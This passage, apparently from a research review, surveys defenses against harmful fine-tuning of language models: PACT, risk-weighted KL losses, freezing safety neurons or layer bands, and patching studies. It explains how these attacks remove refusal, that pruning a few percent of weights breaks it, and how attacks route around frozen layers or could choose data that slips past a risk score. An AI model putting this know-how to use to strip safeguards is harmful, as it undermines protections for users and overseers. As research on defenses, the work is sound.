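A customer of a fine-tuning service can't replace the loss but can choose the data. Nobody adapted the attacks in the table to the constrained loss. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *No, of Course I Can!*, found that fine-tuning aimed beyond the opening tokens defeats token-level protection. The low ASRs above are therefore good evidence about careless customers and attackers who use standard data, but much weaker evidence about a customer who knows how the provider protects its models.

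### Protecting particular words

The first five positions are a crude guide to where refusal happens. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, select tokens by their role in refusals and protect them at every position. Their method, PACT, scores each token $v$ in the vocabulary by how much more probable the aligned model finds it than the base model does, averaged over the aligned model's own answers to harmful requests:

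$$d(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})-p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

PACT then protects the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and a comma.

To test whether these tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed the tokens' scores in the base model as it answered harmful requests. Boosting all 50 cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas boosting 50 random tokens had almost no effect. This suggests that boosting the safety tokens is enough to make a model refuse. The experiment is weaker evidence that refusal depends on these particular words, because blocking all 50 raised the ASR only to 41.5%, so the model could often avoid a harmful answer without them.

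During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is a KL divergence that keeps the model's probabilities for the safety tokens near those of a frozen aligned model, with more weight on tokens that have higher scores. However, the frozen model's alignment is also shallow. Its probabilities depend on the training answer up to the current token, so if that answer is harmful, the frozen model becomes less likely to refuse and its probabilities become a poor target.

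PACT deals with this by asking the frozen model for a second prediction with the user's request removed. It then mixes the raw scores from the two:

$$z_{\text{mix}}=(1-c_t)\,z_{\text{full}}+c_t\,z_{\text{no request}}$$

The share $c_t$ depends on how widely the model being trained spreads its probability among the safety tokens. A model about to refuse concentrates its probability on a few of them, so a wide spread suggests the model may not refuse and increases the share of the second prediction. The formula keeps $c_t$ between about 0.27 and 0.73 at the start of the answer, and $c_t$ decreases at later positions.

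The ablation suggests that this correction matters more than the choice of tokens. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on news classification with 10% harmful data and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The rate was 73.0% with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary, 69.0% with the penalty restricted to the safety tokens, and 51.5% when those tokens were also weighted by score. Adding the correction based on the prediction without the request reduced it to 10.5%. In the final version, the correction fades at later positions. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was higher, at 13.5%, but it did slightly better on another benchmark and on the classification task.

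The main experiments used LoRA for three epochs on 5,000 training examples, 500 of them harmful. The table below gives the HarmBench ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K with this mixture.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
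| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

PACT did best on all four models, except in a few cases on other benchmarks or datasets, and it reduced usefulness only slightly. Qwen's GSM8K accuracy was 80.9% with PACT, close to the 81.7% from ordinary fine-tuning. With the constrained loss, accuracy was 56.0%, slightly below its level before fine-tuning. But Qwen with PACT still answered 29.5% of the harmful requests, about four times as many as before fine-tuning. PACT also protected less well as the harmful share of the fine-tuning data grew. On news classification, Qwen's ASR was 6.0% with no harmful data, 9.0% with 5% and 13.5% with 10%, the largest share tested.

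These experiments are better evidence about contaminated data than about a determined attacker. Wang and colleagues mixed in harmful examples from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests, without tailoring them to PACT. Over five epochs, PACT kept the raw scores of the safety tokens much closer to their original values than the ordinary loss did, but the scores still declined gradually.

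The results for the constrained loss are much worse here than in the original tests. Longer training may be one reason. With 5,000 examples in batches of two, three epochs take 7,500 updates, while the attack with 100 harmful examples took at most 50. A constraint that only slows change should become less effective over a longer run. The models, data and benchmarks also differ, and the benchmark alone makes a large difference. For the same fine-tuned Qwen model, the ASR was 80.0% on HarmBench but 10.9% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

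### Adjusting the constraint to the data

A provider might prefer to restrain harmful examples heavily and ordinary ones hardly at all. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, do this with a risk score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 for each batch of training data. Here $t$ counts training steps, not token positions. The score sets the balance between learning the data and staying close to the original model:

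$$L_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_t\,L_{\text{KL}},\qquad \lambda_t=0.1+0.8\,s_t$$

The weight on staying close to the original model is 90% for a batch that looks entirely harmful and 10% for one that looks harmless. The score can come from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which grades the model's answers, or from a simple classifier that reads the original model's internal activations at the end of the request. The classifier version takes no longer than ordinary fine-tuning but needs about twice the peak memory. The constrained loss needs the same amount, since both methods have to keep a copy of the original model in memory.

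Goel and colleagues first trained five models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters for 20 epochs on a dataset of 300 examples, all harmful. ASRs were 96% to 97% with the ordinary loss, 4.3% to 14.0% with the constrained loss, and 1.7% to 9.1% with the risk-based method. Both the training examples and the test requests came from HEx-PHI, and it is unclear from the paper whether they overlapped.

This test can't show much about the risk score, because every batch is harmful and the right response is always to constrain it heavily. A fixed 90% weight did about as well, with attack success rates of 9.3% on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the adaptive version.

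Mixed data is a better test. When harmful examples made up 1% to 9% of an Alpaca training set, the risk-based method kept the attack success rate between 1.0% and 9.0%, compared with 3.3% to 12.0% for the constrained loss and 63% to 95% for the ordinary loss. The models' win rates on ordinary instructions were at most six percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

The method did less well when the training data looked harmless, probably because a low risk score relaxes the constraint. The training requests in identity shifting are themselves innocent, such as how to send an email. After this attack, Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of 16.0% with the risk-based method, not far below the 22.8% with the ordinary loss. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, had an ASR of 19.0% after fine-tuning on the harmless GSM8K dataset, but only 1.7% after training on the 300 harmful examples.

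None of these attacks targeted the risk score. An attacker who knew about it would have reason to choose data that scores low, and the identity-shifting results suggest that the method offers little protection against such data.

Goel and colleagues also report better results for the constrained loss than Wang and colleagues do. On Qwen2.5-7B, it held the ASR below 10% in their mixed-data tests, whereas the HarmBench figures for the same model reached 80.0%. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark, as the StrongREJECT result suggests. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, Goel and colleagues found that the constrained loss failed sharply at higher learning rates, while their own method stayed stable from $2\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-4}$. A provider can manage this weakness on its own servers, where it controls both the loss and the learning rate, if it tests the constraint at the rate its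 customers will use.

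## Freezing the neurons and layers that carry refusal

The constrained loss and PACT limit how far a model's output probabilities can move, but leave every weight free to change. Freezing does the opposite. The provider picks out the weights that seem to carry refusal and holds them fixed while the customer's data changes the rest. In the training program, this adds one factor to the usual update:

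$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,(1-m_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the mask $m_i$ is 1 for a frozen weight and 0 otherwise. Like the constrained loss, the mask works only when the provider runs the fine-tuning. The provider must also choose which weights to freeze.

### Finding weights that matter only for refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusal and for little else. They scored each weight by estimating how much the loss would change if they set that weight to zero:

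$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

They calculated the score once on refusals of harmful instructions and once on helpful answers to ordinary ones. Many weights score highly on both, because a model has to understand a request and form a sentence before it can refuse. Wei and colleagues therefore took the top $q$% of weights for refusal in each row of a matrix and discarded any that were also in the top $p$% for usefulness:

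$$S(p,q)=S_{\text{refusal}}(q)\setminus S_{\text{useful}}(p)$$

When both settings are 5% and a row has 4,096 weights, the method starts with the 205 weights that have the highest refusal scores and drops any that are also among the 205 most useful.

Zeroing fewer than 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat this way raised the ASR from 0% to over 90%. Average accuracy on six language tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Removing the top refusal weights without the subtraction also destroyed refusal, but accuracy fell to about 35%, roughly chance level. Wei and colleagues count any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so their ASR is the share of requests that the model did not openly refuse.

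Some researchers call each individual weight a neuron. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a neuron as a whole row or column of a weight matrix. Its method switches off one neuron at a time, measures how much the layer's output changes, and keeps the neurons that matter for every harmful query in a collection. Switching off about 0.5% of neurons, chosen this way, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off the same number at random raised it only to 6.0%.

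### Removing a part and keeping it

These experiments show that refusal fails without the located weights. A freezing defense relies on a different assumption, that refusal survives any change to the other weights as long as the located ones stay fixed.

Freezing a neuron that refusal depends on may not preserve refusal. Suppose one neuron outputs $d=1$ for harmful requests and 0 otherwise, and a later weight $a=4$ turns this into a refusal score of $a\times d$. Setting the neuron to zero abolishes refusal, so a removal test would correctly show that the neuron matters. But if a provider freezes the neuron, fine-tuning can still abolish refusal by lowering $a$ to zero. Training could also change earlier layers so that a harmful request no longer activates the neuron.

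*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) comes closer to testing what preserving part of a model can achieve. It identifies about 5% of neurons as safety neurons and copies their activations from an aligned model into an unaligned one, which makes the unaligned model safer. However, the method needs the aligned model's activations while the unaligned model is running. Freezing preserves only a neuron's weights, so its activations can still change if training alters its inputs.

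### Freezing the located weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores.

| Share of weights frozen | ASR, 10 examples | ASR, 50 examples | ASR, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
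| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

They judged freezing effective only when fine-tuning on ten examples with more than half of the neurons frozen. Even then, the model failed to refuse 23% of harmful requests. When fine-tuning on 100 examples, freezing up to 48% of the weights made no measurable difference.

The frozen sets were far larger than the 3% whose removal breaks refusal. Their unusual percentages match the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 96% of this model's parameters. The most effective removal sets came from weights ranked in roughly the top 3% to 9% for refusal, so even the smallest frozen set probably contained them. Freezing those weights did nothing to preserve refusal.

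This was also an easy test, because the training data were harmless and nobody was trying to get around the frozen weights. The ASRs are much higher than the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found after a full pass through Alpaca, perhaps partly because Wei and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. That affects the ASRs themselves more than the comparison between rows. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism, which would be easy if the mechanism occupies only a small part of the model.

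### Freezing a band of layers

Freezing whole layers worked better than freezing scattered weights. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao et al., 2024) introduced Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which freezes a continuous band of layers near the middle of the model and trains the rest.

To find the band, Li and colleagues put normal and malicious questions into the same template. The template always ends with the same token, so the vector at that position is identical for every question when it enters the first layer. Differences appear only as the model draws in information from the question. For each layer $k$, they compared the angle between the vectors for a normal question $n$ and a malicious one $m$ with the angle for two normal questions:

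$$g_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\angle\left(v^k_{n},v^k_{m}\right)-\angle\left(v^k_{n},v^k_{n'}\right)\right]$$

The gap was close to zero in the first few layers, widened in the middle layers and then levelled off. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training because the three base models they could examine showed no noticeable gap in any layer.

The layers where the gap opens give only a rough band. To locate its edges more precisely, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights inside it by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. They used harmless questions because the models already refused nearly all harmful ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally refused 169 of the 721. Multiplying the weights in layers 9 to 14 by 1.15 raised this to 237, and extending the band down to layer 6 raised it to 297. Adding layer 5 reduced it to 189, so they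 set the final band at layers 6 to 14. On Phi-3-mini, they shrank the weights instead and looked for the band that gave the fewest refusals.

They then fine-tuned four models on three datasets that contained no harmful requests. One was ordinary conversation data. In the "implicit" dataset, every answer began with a phrase like "Sure, the answer is:". In the backdoor dataset, answers began this way when the instruction included a trigger phrase, and half of the examples were ordinary. The table gives the average share of 520 malicious questions that the models did not refuse, which was 2.8% before fine-tuning.

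| Fine-tuning data | All weights trained | Scattered weights frozen | Layer band frozen (SPPFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3% | 28.1% | 6.3% |
| Implicit | 60.8% | 59.0% | 5.6% |
| Backdoor | 60.5% | 59.1% | 7.0% |

Freezing the band kept the rate below 10% for every model on every dataset. For Phi-3-mini on the implicit data, the rate was 3.3% instead of 87.7%. Li and colleagues' models matched the reference answers about as well with the band frozen as with every weight trained, and general knowledge scores hardly changed. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) objects that freezing inherently limits how well a model can adapt, and a customer who needed to teach the model something further from ordinary conversation might find freezing more limiting.

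The middle column shows that Wei and colleagues' approach gave almost no protection when repeated with the same proportion of weights frozen as in SPPFT. Li and colleagues suspect that the scattered weights it freezes have more to do with understanding language than with safety. Another likely reason is that a layer with only scattered weights frozen can still learn to do something different, whereas a fully frozen layer still turns a given input into the same output. Freezing other continuous blocks of layers did not preserve refusal either, so protection depends on which layers are frozen as well as on freezing a continuous block.

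### Harmful examples in the mix

The implicit and backdoor data train the model to open its answers agreeably, but never to comply with a harmful request. A model whose middle layers still recognize malicious questions can apparently learn that opening without using it in every answer. Li and colleagues also tested harmful examples, which train directly against refusal, by adding 50, 100 or 200 of them to 1,000 ordinary examples.

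| Share of malicious questions answered | 50 harmful | 100 harmful | 200 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, all weights trained | 26.0% | 53.7% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2, band frozen | 7.9% | 25.6% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3-mini, all weights trained | 59.4% | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| Phi-3-mini, band frozen | 8.1% | 23.3% | 78.8% |

SPPFT did better in every case than Lisa, a defense that penalizes large changes to the weights. With 50 harmful examples, about 5% of the data, SPPFT preserved most of the refusals. With 200, about 17%, it lost most of them, so it suits accidental contamination better than a deliberate attack.

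Nobody took the frozen band into account when choosing these mixtures. When Lee and colleagues later froze the published bands and trained the other layers on 100 purely harmful examples, refusal fell to 19% or lower.

### Locating the weights again after freezing

Wei and colleagues proposed, but did not test, that fine-tuning works around frozen weights by another route. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by freezing the important weights, repeating the attack and then identifying again which weights were important.

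Their attack trained Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on 100 harmful examples in a single language, and it weakened refusal in other languages too. After training in English, for instance, Qwen's rate of harmful answers in Chinese rose from zero to 48.6%. To find out which weights were responsible, Poppi and colleagues scored each one by the effect of the change that the attack had made to it:

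$$s_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left|\left(\theta_i^{\text{attacked}}-\theta_i^{\text{original}}\right)\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

Wei and colleagues' score is the special case where the attacked weight is zero. Poppi and colleagues took the top 20% of weights for each of several languages and kept those common to all of them.

They froze this shared set in the original model, ran the same attack again and located a new shared set. Then they copied only the new set's values after the attack into the original model. If the attack had instead weakened refusal through these new weights, the copied values alone should have the same kind of effect. The table gives the results for Qwen after training on English data. An answer counts as harmful only if two evaluators agree.

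| Harmful answers from Qwen-2-7B | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| After the full attack | 50.8% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| First set copied in | 31.7% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| New set copied in, found after freezing | 30.5% | 23.2% | 16.2% | 30.8% | 17.5% |

The new set did about as much damage as the first in English, Italian and Bengali, and somewhat less in Chinese and Arabic. These harmful-answer rates support the idea of a second route. Poppi and colleagues also present the lack of overlap between the two sets as evidence, but this follows from the formula. A frozen weight does not change, so its score is zero and it cannot be in the new set.

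The first set contained about 9% of the weights, because its lists each covered 20% of the weights and shared 45.8% of their entries. After freezing, the lists were almost identical, so the new set contained nearly the full 20%. The second route may be more spread out than the first, needing about twice as many weights for a similar effect. Freezing might still slow an attack, even if it doesn't stop it. These rates come from the models with copied weights, so they don't measure how much freezing reduced the attack's success.

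Poppi and colleagues used the same attack settings in both runs. They did not need to redesign the attack to avoid the frozen weights, because gradient descent reduces the loss through whichever weights it can change. An attacker can therefore get around the freeze without knowing which weights are frozen.

### Disagreement about where refusal is

Researchers disagree about where refusal is located in a model. Zhao and colleagues find most safety neurons in the attention matrices (77% in Llama-2-7B-Chat) and report that switching off those in the first ten layers nearly eliminates that model's refusals. Li and colleagues consider the very first layers irrelevant to recognizing malice and place the relevant layers in the same model at 6 to 14. Wei and colleagues find that refusal and usefulness are easier to separate in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

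Studies also disagree about how much safety neurons and weights overlap across languages. Zhao and colleagues report that safety neurons in different languages usually overlap by less than 30%, while Poppi and colleagues find that the important weights for two languages overlap by half or more. The two methods measure different things, since Zhao and colleagues look for neurons that respond to harmful queries in an intact model, and Poppi and colleagues look for weights that an attack has changed. But a provider has to choose one set to freeze, and removing any one of several quite different sets can break refusal, so fine-tuning can still change the sets left unfrozen.

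### Newer safety-neuron defenses

Zhao and colleagues' method, RSN-Tune, strengthens refusal by training only the safety neurons that a model doesn't also use for general tasks. Customers' fine-tuning should then be less likely to disturb those neurons. After fine-tuning on GSM8K arithmetic problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness score of 26.0 with RSN-Tune and 41.0 without it. Mistral-7B scored 41.0 with it and 79.0 without it. These improvements are substantial, but models that give harmful answers this often are still far from safe.

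In *SafeNeuron*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use freezing during the developer's own safety training to build a backup, with the aim that refusal survives if someone later disables the original safety neurons. They find feed-forward neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, freeze them, and train the rest of the model to prefer safe answers. They can repeat these steps, adding newly found neurons to the frozen set each time. The frozen neurons remain active during this training, so the loss alone does not force the other weights to work without them. The main evidence for a backup is therefore the pruning test, in which they disable the safety neurons and report much better resistance. Fine-tuning is a different threat because it can change the original neurons and the backup together.

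*NeST* (2026) freezes the whole model except for groups of safety neurons, the reverse of the usual arrangement. It trains those neurons on refusals and helpful answers, then merges the changes into the weights. The developer stores the list of neurons and groups separately and can use it to strengthen the same neurons in later fine-tuned versions of the model. A provider could do this after a customer's training, but anyone with a downloaded copy can change the strengthened neurons as easily as any others.

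Plain freezing worked somewhat better in a more recent test than in Wei and colleagues' test. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task and averaged its harmfulness score over direct requests and three kinds of prompt attack. The score was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% of the parameters frozen, 21.4 with 30% and 18.4 with 50%. The extra safety tuning, the task data and the harm measure could all help explain the difference from Wei and colleagues' result. Kim and colleagues argue that information about safety is spread over too many individual weights, and they reached 14.7 with 10% frozen by protecting combinations of weights instead.

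Most of these tests did not involve an attacker who knew what the defense protected.

| Protected part | Test | Did the attacker know the protected set? |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered weights (Wei and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on Alpaca | No |
| Layer band (Li and colleagues) | Ordinary, implicit, backdoor and mixed harmful data | No |
| Layer band, tested again by Lee and colleagues | Fine-tuning on harmful data | Yes |
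| Weights shared across languages (Poppi and colleagues) | Same harmful fine-tuning, before and after freezing | Not used to design the attack |
| Separated safety neurons (RSN-Tune) | Fine-tuning on GSM8K | No |
| Backup safety neurons (SafeNeuron) | Pruning of safety neurons | Yes, but without fine-tuning |
| Combinations of weights (Kim and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on an ordinary task | No |

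## Where the harmful change goes when layers are frozen

Poppi and colleagues showed that harmful fine-tuning can weaken refusal through different weights when the original ones are frozen. But the different weights were spread over nearly a fifth of the model, so it was hard to tell from them how the attack had changed. In an October 2026 preprint, Lee and colleagues instead froze whole layers and measured the depth at which an attacked model could still return to refusing.

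Their hundred-example attack trained LoRA matrices on the attention weights for three epochs, or 75 updates in batches of four. They attacked each of six models three times with a different random seed each time, which changed the training examples, the test prompts and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. They counted an answer as a refusal if its first 400 characters contained a stock refusal phrase and the original model assigned the text a high enough probability to rule out gibberish.

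### What the attack leaves intact

Lee and colleagues first checked whether attacked models still represent harmful and harmless requests differently. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations as input, on the clean model and applied it unchanged to the attacked one. The probe scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, layer and seed. A classifier based only on the words in the prompts did so 83% to 85% of the time.

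So the difference survives, but safety training may account for little of it. A trained probe separated the same prompts 91% to 94% of the time in three base models with no safety training, compared with 95% to 98% in their safety-trained versions. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' report of no gap in base models, though a probe can detect differences that the average angles they measured miss.

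Recognizing harm and refusing may also be partly separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of a user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the template tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. Omitting those template tokens reduced Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. If the two are separate, an attack could stop a model from refusing without impairing its ability to recognize harm.

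### Copying a clean state into the attacked model

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations during one run with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in one layer's activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

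Lee and colleagues patched between two models instead of two prompts. Each layer $\ell$ of a language model receives a running vector for every token, adds its own contribution and passes the result on. In simplified form,

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

They ran the clean and attacked models on identical tokens, replaced the attacked model's $h_\ell$ with the clean model's at one layer, and let the attacked model's remaining layers finish the computation. They repeated this for every new token of the answer, feeding both models the token the patched model had just chosen. If the attacked model then refused, the clean state at that layer was enough to restore refusal.

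On Llama-3.1-8B, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31, refusal came back abruptly. The refusal rate was at most 5% with layer 12 patched, 77% to 91% with layer 15 patched, and 90% to 93% with layer 18 patched. Patching the last layer hands over the clean model's own prediction, so it gives a ceiling, which was 92% to 96%. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer where the refusal rate under patching, $R(\ell)$, reaches half the ceiling:

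$$\ell^*=\min\{\ell : R(\ell)\ge\tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{ceiling}}\}$$

In these runs, patching in the clean state at layer 15 restored refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patched layer also carries the effects of the clean layers before it, so this patch undoes the damage in layers 0 to 15 all at once and doesn't show that layer 15 itself produces refusals. The result shows that a clean state from the first sixteen layers is sufficient for refusal, even though the attack also changed the sixteen layers above them. This could suggest that freezing the lower layers would keep the model safe.

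Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the input could lead to different conclusions. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with thresholds of a quarter and three quarters of the ceiling, and the transition on the unfrozen Llama stayed at layer 15. They also tested whether patching in a state from any other prompt would turn a harmful answer into a refusal. Clean states from a harmless prompt produced at most 10% refusals at any layer, while those from a different harmful prompt produced 47% to 55% at layer 18. The patch therefore restores something tied to harmful requests, and partly to the particular request.

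In a separate set of Llama runs, the average depth also increased with the number of harmful examples, from layer 12 after five to layer 17 after 100.

### Freezing every layer up to the transition

Lee and colleagues then froze every layer from the bottom of the model up to the measured transition and repeated the attack on the layers above. On Llama-3.1-8B they froze layers 0 to 17, which covers the transition in both sets of runs. As a control, they froze the same number of layers from the top down, to test whether having fewer trainable weights would weaken the attack regardless of which layers were frozen.

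The table gives ranges over the three seeds. "Unsafe" is the share of answers to harmful prompts that the safety classifier Llama-Guard rates unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, lower layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
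| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Explicit refusal disappeared on all six models, just as it did with no layers frozen. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama's full weight matrices instead of using LoRA, the attack also succeeded and refusal again ended at 0% to 1%, so the failure does not come from LoRA.

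They count this as an adaptive attack because the attacker knows which layers are frozen. But as in Poppi and colleagues' experiment, the attacker did not have to redesign the attack to get around the freeze.

Unlike this freeze, SPPFT also lets fine-tuning change the layers below its frozen band. When Lee and colleagues tested the published bands on Li and colleagues' four models, the attack reduced refusal rates from more than 92% to between 0% and 19%. The 19% came from Gemma-2B, where freezing an equally wide band higher up, as a control, gave 4% to 15%. They could not distinguish the published band's effect from the control's on any of the four models.

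Lee and colleagues say the original SPPFT evaluation used backdoor or ordinary data, but Li and colleagues' most harmful mixture had already exposed the weakness. The new test also showed that the position of the frozen band made little difference when the data was purely harmful.

In a further experiment, the attack could change only the bottom four layers. It reduced refusal to between 0% and 32% on all six models, and Llama-Guard rated 50% to 95% of the answers unsafe. This may explain why a middle band is hard to defend, since any band that stops above those four layers leaves them open to attack.

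### Moving the boundary upward

Lee and colleagues attacked models with some layers frozen, then patched those models to see how the attack had changed. They did this most fully on Llama-3.1-8B, where they raised the frozen boundary in steps.

| Layers frozen on Llama-3.1-8B | Transition depth in the three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
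| 0 to 23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0 to 27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Part of this pattern follows from the method. The clean and attacked models are identical in the frozen layers, so copying a state from one to the other there changes nothing. When layers 0 to 17 are frozen, the transition therefore cannot appear below layer 18, whatever the attack does.

Freezing layers 0 to 17 pushed the harmful change further up than the freeze required. The attacker could still change layer 18, but patching layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals, and the transition came ten layers above the boundary. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15, so the damage does not simply settle in the lowest layers available. It moved far only when the freeze covered the layers the unrestricted attack had relied on.

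Patching in the opposite direction supported the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues took the model attacked with layers 0 to 17 frozen and copied its states into the clean Llama. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this reduced the clean model's refusal rate from at least 93% to zero. States from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the rate at 70% to 85%, so copying in another model's states does not by itself explain the drop to zero. The reverse test adds evidence because the two tests can disagree. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoring a behavior with clean activations shows that those activations are sufficient for it, whereas breaking it with corrupted ones shows that the clean ones are necessary.

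The other five models each had one frozen boundary, and their transitions moved less.

| Model | Highest frozen layer | Transition, nothing frozen | Transition, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 15 | 15, 15, 15 | 17, 17, 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16 | 15, 15, 18 | 18, 18, 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 20 | 19, 19, 19 | 23, 22, 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31 | 31, 31, 31 | 35, 36, 40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 39 | 36, 40, 40 | 43, 43, 43 |

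On Tulu, the transition is only one layer above the lowest value the method allows. On OLMo-2-7B and Yi, the transition was already above the boundary in some runs with no frozen layers, so the freeze may not have covered the whole region in use. These five results are compatible with relocation, but the strong evidence for it comes from Llama. All of the evidence comes from one harmful dataset, one training objective and attacks of at most 100 examples.

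The weight changes fit the same account, because the attack made up for having fewer matrices to train by changing each one more. As Lee and colleagues raised the boundary on Llama, the total weight change fell to 0.55 times that of the unrestricted attack, while the average change per trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times its earlier size.

Some defenses penalize the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the aligned ones instead of freezing layers. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that harmful training can get around this restriction too. In its experiment, the distance stayed stable under a strict limit, but the harmfulness score still surged between steps 60 and 600 of harmful training. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that many settings of the weights are equally close to the aligned model and some of them are harmful.

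### What the transition depth locates

The Llama experiments are hard to reconcile with a single site of refusal. In the unrestricted attack, the upper layers also changed, yet a clean state at layer 15 was enough to restore refusal, so those changes could not abolish refusal by themselves. When the lower layers were frozen, training produced different changes in the upper layers that did abolish it. The transition depth therefore shows where one particular attack did its damage, but it is much weaker evidence of where refusal is located in the clean model.

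Lee and colleagues removed the clean model's refusal direction, a direction in the activations that refusal depends on, at different depths. The last layers to write that direction were above the transition depth measured after an attack in two models and below it in two. Removing the direction at the final layer alone also eliminated refusal. The transition depth therefore did not predict where the clean model wrote its refusal signal.

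Patching gives yet another pattern when the fine-tuning data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ASR to zero with extra safety training, then fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, which raised the ASR to 59.6%. They patched only the position that predicts the first word of the answer and measured the margin by which refusal words outscored compliant ones. The effect of patching grew with depth, and a clean state at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin.

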